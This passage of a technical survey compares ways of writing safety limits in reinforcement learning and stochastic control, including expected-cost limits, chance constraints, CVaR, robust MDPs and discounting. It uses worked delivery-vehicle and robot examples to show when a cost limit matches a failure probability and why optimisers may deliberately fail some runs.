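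- **It can be stricter than the chance constraint it replaces.** Yi, Lu and Wu, in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, make this complaint about methods that use CVaR as a stand-in. In the route example, a CVaR of at most 5 over the worst 5% guarantees that costs above 5 have a probability of at most 0.05. But it excludes route B, which meets the chance constraint easily.

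- **Its verdict can change during a run for no good reason.** Suppose the limit is a CVaR of 20 over the worst two-thirds of runs. After one step the vehicle is equally likely to be in town, where the remaining cost is 0, 10 or 30 with equal probability, or on the ring road, where it is always 20. The CVaR is 20 in both places, so the plan is acceptable wherever the vehicle ends up. From the start, however, the CVaR is 22.5 and the plan is unacceptable. This can't happen with a failure probability, because the probability at the start is the average of the probabilities one step later.

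Majumdar and Pavone avoid the last problem by applying a risk measure at each step to the risk calculated for the next step. They admit that the nested result is harder to interpret than a single measure of total cost.

CVaR is also difficult to optimise over many steps. The recursive method that Chow and colleagues proposed can fail to find the best policy, although they presented a proof that it always does. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the method estimates a CVaR return of 100 for actions whose true value is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the error to a gap between the value the recursion calculates and the CVaR of the resulting policy.

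*Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) expresses several of these limits with one formula. It orders all possible runs from lowest to highest cost and takes a weighted average of their costs. Equal weights give the expected cost. Spreading all the weight evenly over the 5% of runs with the highest costs gives CVaR, and putting it all on the last run gives the worst case. A chance constraint corresponds to putting all the weight on the single run 95% of the way through the order.

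Yang and colleagues also measure how much reward is lost under a stricter limit in a small ten-step problem. With no limit, the best policy has an expected reward of 25 and an expected cost of 25. They limit the cost to 15, averaged over all runs, over the worst half, or over the worst tenth. The best policies that use only the current state earn 15.00, 12.07 and 9.40 respectively. Policies that also use the cost so far earn 15.00, 14.40 and 13.93, because they can take risks while that cost is low and switch to safer actions as it builds up. Most of the reward lost by averaging over the worst runs instead of all runs therefore came from ignoring the cost so far.

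### The seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues' seven constraints fit the three senses of safety as follows, where c is the cost at a step, d is a limit on cost and δ is a limit on probability.

| Sense of safety | What the constraint limits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low harm on average | Total cost | E[Σ c] ≤ d |
| | Number of steps in unsafe states | E[number of unsafe steps] ≤ d |
| | Cost at each step, with a limit that can vary | E[c at step h] ≤ d_h for every h |
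| Low probability of failure | Any visit to an unsafe state | Pr[at least one unsafe step] ≤ δ |
| No failure, with probability one | Total cost | Pr[Σ c ≤ d] = 1 |
| | Cost at each step, with a fixed limit | Pr[c at step h ≤ d] = 1 for every h |
| | Cost at each step, with a limit that can vary | Pr[c at step h ≤ d_h] = 1 for every h |

Wachi and colleagues use only two classes, and group the joint chance constraint with the limits on averages. They use Boole's inequality to show that a limit on the average number of unsafe steps is a conservative replacement for the chance constraint. The distinction matters to a designer because a run with six unsafe steps counts six times towards that average but as only one failure under the chance constraint.

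A limit on the expected cost at each step also includes the stage-wise chance constraint as a special case. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the expected cost at step h is the probability of being in an unsafe state at that step.

The three-route example limits the probability that the *total cost* exceeds a budget. This type of limit is not among the seven, but Lu and Yi study it. A designer can turn it into the joint chance constraint by adding the cost so far to the state and treating every state where that cost exceeds the budget as unsafe.

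Tracking the remaining budget also turns a limit on total cost into a limit on each step. Suppose the vehicle has 50 litres of fuel and has used 30. If the next stretch uses at most 20, the total stays within 50. With no discounting and no negative costs, a run stays within its total budget exactly when each step costs no more than what is left. Wachi and colleagues use this to show that the last row of the table includes the other two almost-sure constraints. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea while the system is running, converting the remaining budget and remaining steps into a cap on the cost of the next action. The aim is to prevent isolated unsafe actions, which a policy can take even if it meets its budget on average.

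Wachi and colleagues make the same argument for averages, and conclude that a limit on total expected cost is a special case of per-step limits on average cost. This holds only if the per-step limits can depend on the policy. Suppose the total expected cost over two steps must be at most 1. One policy has an expected cost of 1 and then 0, and another has 0 and then 1. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, but then they also allow a policy that costs 1 at both steps, for a total of 2. So a designer can't reproduce a limit on the total with per-step limits fixed in advance.

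### The worst outcome and the worst model

"Safe in the worst case" can also refer to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which is easy to confuse with the almost-sure constraint. The vehicle's designer, for example, may not know the true probability of an accident on route B. In a *robust MDP*, an *uncertainty set* of possible transition probabilities replaces the usual single set of probabilities, and a policy's value is its expected return under the least favourable member of that set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a decision maker who uses this criterion as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", meaning that they care about the average but are pessimistic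 about unknown probabilities.

Suppose the accident probability on route B is between 0.005 and 0.02, and the collision probability on route C is between 0.08 and 0.12. The highest possible expected cost is then 1 for route B and 0.72 for route C. A limit of 0.75 that has to hold for every model in the set now excludes route B and allows route C, so a vehicle that meets this robust limit could still have a collision on 12% of its trips.

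The worst case over models can be combined with any of the other limits. With a chance constraint of 0.05, route B still passes, because its accident probability is at most 0.02. An almost-sure constraint depends only on which outcomes have a probability above zero, so model uncertainty matters only if the designer is unsure whether an outcome is possible at all.

Chow and colleagues found a precise connection between the two kinds of caution. For a fixed policy, CVaR at level α is the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by changing the transition probabilities without multiplying the probability of any whole trajectory by more than 1/α. At the 5% level, this factor is 20, so the adversary can raise the accident probability on route B from 0.01 to 0.2, for an expected cost of 10, and make the collision on route C certain, for an expected cost of 6. These are the CVaR values in the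 table.

The adversary has to spread this factor over the whole run, so it can't choose the worst possible change at every step. Many robust MDPs are more pessimistic. They commonly use a *rectangular* uncertainty set to keep the calculation manageable, and in the strictest version the adversary chooses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. If the only unknown is last night's temperature, every road can then have its own worst temperature at the same time. However, CVaR protects only against wrong probabilities for events that the model includes, because an accident with a modelled probability of zero still has a probability of zero after the adversary multiplies it by 20.

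### Matching the limit to the harm

A limit on expected cost makes sense for harms that add up, such as wear, fuel use and delay. Ten minutes' delay on each of six trips may be about as bad as an hour's delay on one, and over thousands of trips the average predicts the total well. Majumdar and Pavone consider expected cost justified when the distribution of costs has no long tail. An average is the wrong limit if the people who bear the harm wouldn't accept one run with a cost of 50 in place of ten runs with a cost of 5.

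An expected-cost guarantee can also sound like a chance constraint. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, but this is the probability that the learning process keeps the expected cost within its limit. The paper warns that individual runs can still exceed the limit. A reader who sees "safe with 99% probability" in such a result should check whether the 99% refers to runs of the system or to confidence that the average cost is within its limit.

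A chance constraint suits a single irreversible event, such as a crash or the loss of a spacecraft, because reducing small harms can't offset a higher probability of that event. If the event covers a wide range of severities, the designer needs to define several events or use CVaR.

An almost-sure constraint suits a physical limit that the system can reliably respect. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a vehicle that must not run out of fuel between two cities. They argue that safety on average or with high probability is of no use to an agent that comes to harm. They also require the budget to hold throughout the run. This is stricter than limiting the final total when costs can be negative, as they are when the vehicle refuels, because the vehicle can run out before it reaches a filling station even if the route provides enough fuel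 in total.

The designer must also say whether the limit applies during learning or only afterwards. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for total-cost limits usually aim for safety only after learning, while those for almost-sure limits at each step usually aim for it during learning as well. This difference matters much more for a vehicle that learns on public roads than for one that learns in a simulator.

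The choice also depends on which algorithms and software are available. Wachi and colleagues list 23 algorithms for limits on expected total cost and only four for joint chance constraints, and the open-source packages they recommend mostly support limits on total cost, either on average or almost surely. A team with a deadline has a good reason to use existing tools. If it uses one that limits average cost, it should describe the result that way, even if its original requirement concerned the probability of a crash.

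### When no policy can promise zero

Guaranteeing that a failure never happens is realistic when disturbances are bounded. Suppose a robot has to stop before it reaches a wall, and its stopping position is never off by more than 15 centimetres. If it aims to stop more than 15 centimetres short, it never reaches the wall.

Now suppose the error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Aiming 23 centimetres short of the wall gives about a 1% chance of hitting it. A gap of 31 centimetres reduces this to 0.1%, and 48 centimetres to one in a million. No finite gap reduces it to zero, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. If similar disturbances also push the robot when it stands still, then even standing still violates the worst-case constraint, and the feasible set is empty.

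*Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets* (2018) gives this as a limitation of worst-case methods in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) adds that worst-case control can be needlessly cautious if the designer will accept some violations. Its method needs only the mean and variance of the disturbances, not a bound on them.

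Hard limits on a machine's controls raise a similar problem. A thruster has a maximum force, so it can't respond in proportion to an arbitrarily large gust. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) explains that a controller whose plan includes a linear response to gusts can guarantee staying within the limit only by setting that response to zero, which means ignoring the gusts. The paper keeps the hard limit and caps the size of the disturbance to which the controller responds. According to *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees* (2023), the more common solution is to relax the hard limit to a chance constraint.

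Gusts can't be infinitely strong, so the problem could lie in the normal distribution rather than in the demand for zero failures. If physics supplies a genuine bound, the designer should use it. Often, though, the bound is just a convenient cut-off, and by choosing it the designer accepts a failure probability without stating it. Suppose the designer ignores disturbances of more than four standard deviations. If the normal distribution is accurate and a run includes 1,000 independent disturbances, about 6% of runs will contain at least one that the guarantee doesn't cover.

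### Choosing δ

A good way to choose δ is to start from the number of runs. If a company makes 50,000 trips a year, δ = 0.01 per trip allows an average of 500 crashes a year. To average at most one crash every two years, the company needs δ = 0.00001. This calculation also requires the designer to specify whether δ applies to a trip, an hour or the lifetime of a vehicle.

The designer should then find out how low the failure probability can go. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) maximises the probability that a controller reaches a target while staying in a safe region. One minus this maximum is the smallest δ that any policy can meet. If this δ is too high given the harm a failure would cause, the designer has to change the system or decide not to deploy it.

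The policy with the lowest failure probability can be very cautious, so the paper also plots performance against the probability of success. Doing the same for the vehicle with ten stretches of road gives these results:

| Plan | Crash probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Wait throughout | 0% | 0 |
| Drive five stretches slowly and wait for the rest | 0.5% | 29.9 |
| Drive all ten slowly | 1.0% | 59.7 |
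| Drive five slowly, then five fast | 10.1% | 77.7 |
| Drive all ten fast | 18.3% | 91.5 |

Each extra tenth of a percentage point of crash probability adds about 6 points until the probability reaches 1%, and about 0.2 points after that. A company considering a limit of 5% would give up very little by allowing only 1%.

However, the company should not choose δ from this curve alone, because the curve depends on the reward. If the company picks a new δ from the curve every time fares rise, its safety limit also depends on the reward. The curve also leaves out the harm to other people, which should determine the maximum δ. The company can then use the curve to decide how far below that maximum to set δ.

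If the designer has estimated the transition probabilities from data, the limit given to the optimiser should also be a little lower than the limit in the requirement. Lu and Yi's algorithm subtracts a margin from δ before it searches for a policy, so that estimation errors don't push the true failure probability over the limit. A smaller margin allows more policies but needs more data. In their bounds, the number of samples needed to certify safety grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many samples.

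## When an expected-cost limit can replace a chance constraint

Software that can only limit expected total cost can still enforce a chance constraint if the cost is 1 the first time the system fails and 0 at every other step. The expected total cost then equals the probability of failure, so limiting the expected cost also limits that probability. With most other costs, two policies can have the same expected total cost but very different probabilities of failure.

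### Charging for failure once

The failure probability Pr[τ ∈ F] is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 if the trajectory τ is in the failure event F and 0 otherwise. A constrained MDP (CMDP) can limit this probability if the indicator equals a sum of per-step costs c(s, a) that each depend only on the state and action at that step.

The delivery vehicle meets this condition. A crashed vehicle stays crashed, so failure is *absorbing*, and the vehicle can crash at most once in a run. Let the cost be 1 at the moment of the crash and 0 at every other step, before or after. The total cost C(τ) is then 1 for a run with a crash and 0 for a run without one, so

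E[C(τ)] = 1 × Pr[τ ∈ F] + 0 × Pr[τ ∉ F] = Pr[τ ∈ F]

The limit E[C(τ)] ≤ δ therefore allows exactly the same policies as the chance constraint. If the vehicle always drives fast, the first stretch has an expected cost of 0.02. A vehicle that has already crashed incurs no further cost, so the second stretch has an expected cost of 0.98 × 0.02, the third 0.98² × 0.02, and so on. The ten terms add up to 0.183, which is the crash probability.

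A crash depends on the *next* state, but c(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. One solution is to split the crashed state in two. The vehicle spends one step in an entry state, which has a cost of 1, and then moves to a permanent state, which has a cost of 0. A run with a fixed length then needs an extra step at the end, or a crash on the last stretch would not be counted. Another solution is to set the cost of each action to its probability of causing a crash, which is 0.02 for a fast stretch and 0.001 for a slow one as long as the vehicle is intact. Both solutions give the same expected total cost.

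Many failures are not absorbing. A warehouse robot can enter a forbidden aisle, leave and return later. If each visit has a cost of 1, the total cost is the number of visits, and the robot's position alone doesn't show whether a visit is the first. The designer can add a *failure flag* to the state, which switches from no to yes when the robot first enters the aisle and then stays at yes. The cost is 1 on the step when the flag switches and 0 on every other step, and the proof works as before.

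Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, use such a flag with the values reversed. It starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the system first leaves its safe set, so its expected final value is the probability of a safe run. They need the flag because the standard method of solving an MDP works backwards from the last step and requires each cost to depend only on the current state and action. But whether a run has been safe depends on the whole trajectory. The flag reduces that history to one bit and at most doubles the number of states.

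Some failure events require more memory than this. If three near misses in one run count as a failure, the state must include a counter, and if failure means going over a budget, it must include the running total. With a finite horizon, a designer could in principle store the entire history in the state and write every chance constraint as an expected-cost limit, but for most problems that would create too many states to compute with.

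### Discounting gives late failures little weight

Reinforcement learning often deals with runs that have no fixed end, and uses a discount factor γ below 1 to keep the totals finite. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, the paper that introduced the SAILR learning algorithm, prove a version of the equivalence for this setting. Let p_h be the probability that the system has failed by step h. Their chance constraint amounts to

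(1 − γ)(p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …) ≤ δ

The weights (1 − γ)γ^h add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the failure probabilities for all horizons, with larger weights on shorter horizons. A run that fails at step t counts as a failure for horizon t and every longer one, and the weights of those horizons add up to γ^t. This is also the run's discounted cost if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to entering failure. The weighted average therefore equals the expected discounted cost, so the two limits allow the same policies.

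Wagener and colleagues consider this weighting natural, because the discounted return is the same kind of average of undiscounted returns. The mathematics is right, but a designer who reads δ as "the probability of failure" will be badly misled about long runs. Suppose a machine has a probability of 0.001 of failing at each step, and γ is 0.99. The expected discounted cost is

0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.091

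The expected discounted cost is 0.090 if the charge comes one step after the failure, as it does with a separate entry state. The machine passes with δ = 0.1, but its probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and it is certain to fail if it runs forever.

Discounting can also rank policies in the wrong order. A machine that always breaks at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is about 0.0066. A machine that breaks at the start with probability 0.02, and otherwise never breaks, has a discounted cost of 0.02. A limit of 0.01 allows the machine that always breaks and excludes the one that works in 98% of runs.

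The discounted figure can be read as the probability that the machine fails before the run ends, if the run has a 1% chance of ending after each step for unrelated reasons. Such runs last 100 steps on average, and the machine's probability of failing in a run of exactly 100 steps is 0.095, close to the discounted 0.091. Discounting therefore introduces little error if the system will operate for about 100 steps.

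For a fixed run length, the designer can correct for the discount by tightening the limit. In a run of 100 steps, every failure has a weight of at least 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.37, so a discounted limit of 0.0036 keeps the failure probability below 0.01. For 1,000 steps, the smallest weight is 0.00004 and the limit would have to be about 0.0000004, which few useful policies could meet. It is better to give the cost its own discount factor, closer to 1 than the reward's. *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control* (Zhang, Wu and Boulet, 2023) starts from the same chance constraint and defines the cost with a separate discount factor for risk. It also ends each run at the first violation, which has the same effect as making failure absorbing.

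### Equal costs and unequal risks

Without a flag or an absorbing failure, the equivalence can fail even in a tiny problem. One example is a system with one state and two steps, with a choice between a safe action and a risky one at each step. Policy A randomizes once at the start, taking the risky action at both steps with probability 0.1 and the safe action at both steps otherwise. Policy B randomizes independently at each step, taking the risky action with probability 0.1 each time.

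| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, then risky | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Risky, then safe | 0 | 0.09 |
| Safe, then risky | 0 | 0.09 |
| Safe, then safe | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| At least one risky action | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Let the designer choose any cost for each action, and even let the costs at the second step differ from those at the first. Both policies have the same expected cost:

0.1 c₁(risky) + 0.9 c₁(safe) + 0.1 c₂(risky) + 0.9 c₂(safe)

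So any limit on expected cost allows both policies or neither. A chance constraint can allow only one of them, and which one depends on how failure is defined. If a single risky action counts as failure and δ is 0.15, the constraint allows A and excludes B. If failure takes two risky actions, as with a motor that burns out after two overloads in a row, and δ is 0.05, the constraint allows B and excludes A.

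Policy A requires the system to remember its first action, but the same problem arises in systems with no memory. Suppose the system chooses independently at the two steps, possibly with different probabilities, and the chance of any risky action must be at most 0.19. Policy B just meets this requirement. The two policies that take the risky action with probability 0.2 at one step and never at the other both violate it. B's expected cost is exactly halfway between theirs, so at least one of them has an expected cost no higher than B's. Any expected-cost limit that allows B therefore also allows a policy that violates the requirement.

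Adding a flag to the state that records whether the system has already taken a risky action solves the problem here too. The designer can then assign a cost of 1 to the first risky action and 0 to the second, which makes the expected costs 0.10 and 0.19. If only the second has a cost, they become 0.10 and 0.01. No cost defined on the original state and actions can do this.

The reason is that expected cost depends only on how often the system takes each action in each state. The usual name for these frequencies is the *occupancy measure*:

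d(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr[s_t = s and a_t = a]

E[C(τ)] = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) c(s, a)

The second line follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the steps are correlated. In the example, with γ = 1, both policies take an average of 0.2 risky actions and 1.8 safe ones per run. They differ in how the risky actions are distributed over runs, which does not affect the expected cost.

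Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish occupancy measures from "trajectory lotteries", which are probability distributions over whole trajectories. They compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, two of which are useful here. In linear temporal logic, the designer writes a formula that is true or false for each trajectory, such as "always outside the forbidden aisle", and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true. A *reward machine*, such as a two-state failure flag, adds a finite set of extra states that change as the system moves, and the reward can depend on them.

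Subramani and colleagues prove that each of these two methods can express objectives that the other can't. However, their results concern complete rankings of policies, and only policies whose action probabilities depend solely on the current state. A constraint only has to divide policies into allowed and forbidden ones, so a suitable limit could exist even where a matching ranking does not. The two-step example is therefore better evidence about constraints.

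### Counting unsafe steps

A designer who can't or won't add a flag can look for a cost whose total is at least 1 on every run that fails and never negative on any other run. The expected cost is then at least as high as the failure probability, so keeping the expected cost at or below δ guarantees the chance constraint, although it may also exclude policies that meet it.

The most common cost of this kind is 1 for each step in an unsafe state. A run that fails has at least one such step, so

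Pr[at least one unsafe step] ≤ Σ_t Pr[unsafe at step t] = E[number of unsafe steps]

This is Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. Wachi and colleagues use it to prove their result about conservative replacements, which they say mostly follows a theorem in a 2015 paper by Ono and colleagues on robotic space exploration.

An expected-cost limit can sacrifice a lot of reward when unsafe steps come in groups. Suppose the delivery vehicle's designer assigns a cost of 1 to every stretch that ends with the vehicle in the crashed state. A crash on the last stretch then costs 1, and a crash on the first costs 10. Driving slowly all the way has an expected cost of 0.055, although its crash probability is just under 0.01. With an expected-cost limit of 0.01, essentially the best plan is to wait for six stretches and drive slowly for the last four, which earns about 24 points instead of 59.7.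 Driving slowly for four stretches and then waiting would be exactly as safe, and the vehicle waits first only because this definition assigns a higher cost to an earlier crash.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper limit on this loss. It considers runs with steps 0 to T and requires the average share of time in unsafe states to be at most δ/(T + 1), which is the same as at most δ unsafe steps per run. The best return under this substitute is lower than the best return under the chance constraint by at most

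λδT/(T + 1)

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier of the substitute limit, is the rate at which the return increases as the designer relaxes that limit. The theorem assumes that the designer can choose any policy, not just those a particular neural network can represent.

For the vehicle, T is 10 and λ is about 13,200, so the bound permits a loss of up to 120 points, while the actual loss is about 36. The bound is most useful when safety is easy to achieve, because λ is then small. At δ = 0 there is no loss, because zero unsafe steps on average and zero probability of an unsafe step are the same requirement. But a small δ does not guarantee a small loss, because λ can rise as δ falls.

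Because of the division by T + 1, a 1% limit applies to the average fraction of time the system is unsafe, which is easy to mistake for the probability of failure. A system can meet this limit and still have one unsafe step in every 100-step run. The limit therefore doesn't imply a 1% chance constraint, but the chance constraint implies the limit, because if at most 1% of runs contain an unsafe step, the system is unsafe for at most 1% of the time on average.

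Adding a discount makes the substitute less safe as well. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate by how much. Without discounting, their version of the substitute guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. With discounting, it guarantees only κδ, where

κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / [(T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T]

With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, κ is 1.7, so a designer who asks for a failure probability of at most 0.01 is guaranteed only 0.017. With 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300 and the guarantee is useless. The designer can restore the original guarantee by dividing the permitted cost by κ, but this excludes even more policies. Mestres and colleagues still used a discount when they trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, because it worked better in their experiments. They combined it with a smoothed cost that also rewards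 the robot for staying away from the edge of the safe region.

### Limits at each step and limits on the whole run

Boole's inequality also connects stage-wise chance constraints, which apply at each step, with joint ones, which apply to the whole run. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the probability of being in an unsafe state is exactly 0.01 at every step. The joint probability can still be almost anything:

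| How unsafe steps are distributed | Probability of at least one in the run |
|---|---|
| One run in 100 is unsafe at every step, and the rest never are | 0.01 |
| Each step is unsafe independently of the others | 0.63 |
| Every run is unsafe at exactly one step, chosen at random | 1 |

All three systems meet a stage-wise limit of 0.01. Each also averages one unsafe step per run, so no limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can distinguish them either.

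The designer can guarantee a joint limit of δ by choosing stage-wise limits that add up to δ. With equal shares, a joint limit of 0.01 over 100 steps becomes 0.0001 per step. If the danger is concentrated in one step, most of the joint limit then goes unused. Suppose the vehicle's only risk is a junction at step 50, where the probability of an accident is 0.005. The trip is not allowed under equal shares, although its total risk is half of the joint limit. The designer could give the junction a larger share, but would need to know in advance when the vehicle will get there. Limiting the sum of the stage-wise probabilities doesn't require this knowledge, and is the same as limiting the expected number of unsafe steps.

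Schmid and colleagues explain that designers use stage-wise limits because a system that runs forever usually has zero probability of never failing, so no policy can meet a joint constraint. For a task with an end, they argue that a guarantee on the whole trajectory generally makes more sense. They also note that Boole's inequality is especially conservative over long horizons, where the designer most needs the guarantee.

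A single stage-wise limit on a failure flag at the last step is equivalent to a joint chance constraint. Once set, the flag never changes back, so the probability that it is set at the last step equals the probability of any failure during the run.

Wachi and colleagues replace a limit on total expected cost with a limit at each step, equal to the expected remaining budget under the chosen policy. These limits don't help a designer write a requirement, because the designer can calculate them only after choosing a policy.

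### When failure means a high total

Some chance constraints limit the probability of a high total cost, such as a repair bill above a certain amount. Here the substitute comes from Markov's inequality. If costs are never negative, then

Pr[C(τ) ≥ k] ≤ E[C(τ)] / k

because each run with a cost of k or more adds at least k to the sum from which the average comes. To make sure that the probability of a cost of 5 or more is at most 0.05, the designer has to keep the expected cost at or below 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

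Without more information about the distribution of costs, no limit above 0.25 guarantees that the chance constraint is met. With a limit of 0.3, a policy could incur a cost of exactly 5 in 6% of runs and nothing in the rest, which would violate the constraint. But most policies' costs aren't distributed this way, and for them 0.25 is much too strict. It excludes all three of the delivery vehicle's routes from the earlier comparison, whose expected costs are 1, 0.5 and 0.6, although two of the routes meet the chance constraint.

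An expected-cost limit can rule out safe behavior partly because it counts small costs unrelated to failure. Suppose a crash always costs 20,000 dollars. Limiting the average repair bill to 200 dollars per run then guarantees a crash probability of at most 0.01, regardless of other damage. But a vehicle that never crashes and collects 300 dollars of scratches per run would exceed the limit. Excluding scratches from the bill brings the limit closer to the chance constraint. The two are identical if the bill includes only crashes and at most one crash can happen per run.

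The guarantee holds only if costs are never negative, because otherwise savings can offset damage in the expected cost. For example, a run that is equally likely to cost 5 or save 5 has an expected cost of zero, so it satisfies the limit of 0.25 even though it reaches a cost of 5 half the time.

### How far the objection to cost limits holds

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* objects that a CMDP can accept a violation in every run, as long as the amount of violation stays within the limit. Mestres and colleagues say that cumulative and probabilistic constraints are not equivalent, whereas Wagener and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent in their setting. These statements are compatible because they concern different costs. Mestres and colleagues assign a cost to each unsafe step, in systems that may leave the safe region and return, while Wagener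 and colleagues assume that failure is permanent and assign it a cost once.

So the objection is correct about costs that measure the amount of harm or the time spent in danger, which are natural choices for a designer, but wrong about CMDPs in general. If a flag can record the failure event, the chance constraint is itself a limit on expected cost, and an algorithm for CMDPs can in principle handle it. It may still be harder to work with, because a cost that is zero on nearly every run gives a learning algorithm little to learn from.

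When a cost doesn't match the failure event exactly, whether it overstates or understates the chance of failure matters more than by how much. Counting the same failure several times, or counting harmless scratches, excludes some safe policies but never allows one that fails too often. Discounting, averaging over time and letting savings offset damage can all allow such a policy. A safety report that gives only "expected cost at most 0.01" therefore doesn't show how often the system fails. If the cost is 1 at the first failure, with no discount and a horizon as long as a real run, the limit means that at most one run in a hundred fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, a machine that always breaks at step 500 could also meet the limit.

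## How an optimiser uses the failure probability it is allowed

When extra risk brings more reward or lowers cost, the best policy takes that risk until it reaches the allowed failure probability. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, measured this effect for a simulated wheeled robot that must avoid forbidden areas for 15 steps while driving as little as possible. The safest policy succeeds in 94.7% of runs and has an average cost of 11.87. When the required success rate is 90%, the best policy succeeds in exactly 90% of runs and has an average cost of 3.63.

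If a policy's computed failure probability is exactly at the limit, a small error in the computation can mean that the true probability is over it. Schmid and colleagues computed their policy on a coarse grid of positions. When they simulated the robot's continuous motion, it succeeded in only 86.35% of runs, a failure rate of almost 14% instead of 10%. The designer can allow for such errors by subtracting a margin from δ, as Lu and Yi do. A margin does not help, though, when the policy meets the constraint as written but still does something the designer did not want.

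### Failing on purpose

A failed run often has a lower cost than a successful one. A drone that crashes at take-off uses almost no battery, and an airliner that crashes halfway burns only half its fuel. If the objective is to minimise the average cost over all runs, these failures lower the average. Schmid, Miller and colleagues show in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) that the best policy under a chance constraint may therefore deliberately cause some runs to fail.

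The smallest example has one step and two actions. Giving up has a cost of 0 and always fails. Trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required probability of success is 25%.

| Policy | Probability of success | Average cost, all runs | Average cost, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up half the time, otherwise try | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always try | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The standard problem's unique solution is to give up half the time. Always trying would double the success rate without changing the cost of a successful run. Giving up lowers the overall cost only through the runs in which the system doesn't try.

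The same thing happens with a simulated delivery robot that has to reach its target, without entering a forbidden area, in at least 60% of runs. Under the standard objective, the robot hardly leaves its starting point in some runs and takes a long, safe route in the others. Its successful deliveries have an average cost of 21.8 over 1,000 simulations. The alternative that Schmid and colleagues propose lowers that average to 19.7.

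They also varied the required success rate in one environment. As they lowered it, the standard policy's average cost over all runs fell in proportion, but the cost of successful deliveries did not fall. The extra failures were robots that stayed where they were. Accepting more risk would therefore not give a designer faster or lower-cost deliveries.

This behaviour is fine when the designer intends the allowed failures to be used. Schmid and colleagues mention a building whose rooms reach 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23. If the owner accepts warm rooms on 5% of days, the controller can let them warm up on the days when cooling costs the most. The behaviour becomes a problem when the designer meant δ to cover bad luck and the failure can't be undone.

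### Counting only the successful runs

The alternative objective is to minimise the cost of only the runs that succeed, because saving battery has no value if the drone crashes.

Simply dropping the failed runs would create a new incentive. Suppose most successful deliveries cost 15, but on one run the robot has to take a detour that brings the cost to 30. If the robot fails on that run, the 30 disappears from the total. Schmid and colleagues prevent this by giving every run τ a weight a(τ) between 0 and 1, which the optimiser chooses together with the policy:

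minimise E[a(τ) C(τ)] subject to E[a(τ) × 1{τ is safe}] ≥ 1 − δ

The indicator 1{τ is safe} is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. A failed run can't help satisfy the constraint, so its best weight is zero. A successful run also gets zero weight if its cost is too high. The robot on the detour therefore gains nothing by failing, because the optimiser can give that run zero weight even if it succeeds.

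In effect, a required success rate of 60% means minimising the average cost of the cheapest 60% of runs, all of which must be successful. This is close to the opposite of CVaR, which averages over the worst runs. The other 40% can cost any amount without affecting the objective, as the results for four simulated environments show:

| Environment | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | All runs, standard | All runs, new |
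|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

Successful runs used 1% to 24% less energy, depending on the environment, but average energy use over all runs rose, so an operator who pays for the energy of every run would pay more.

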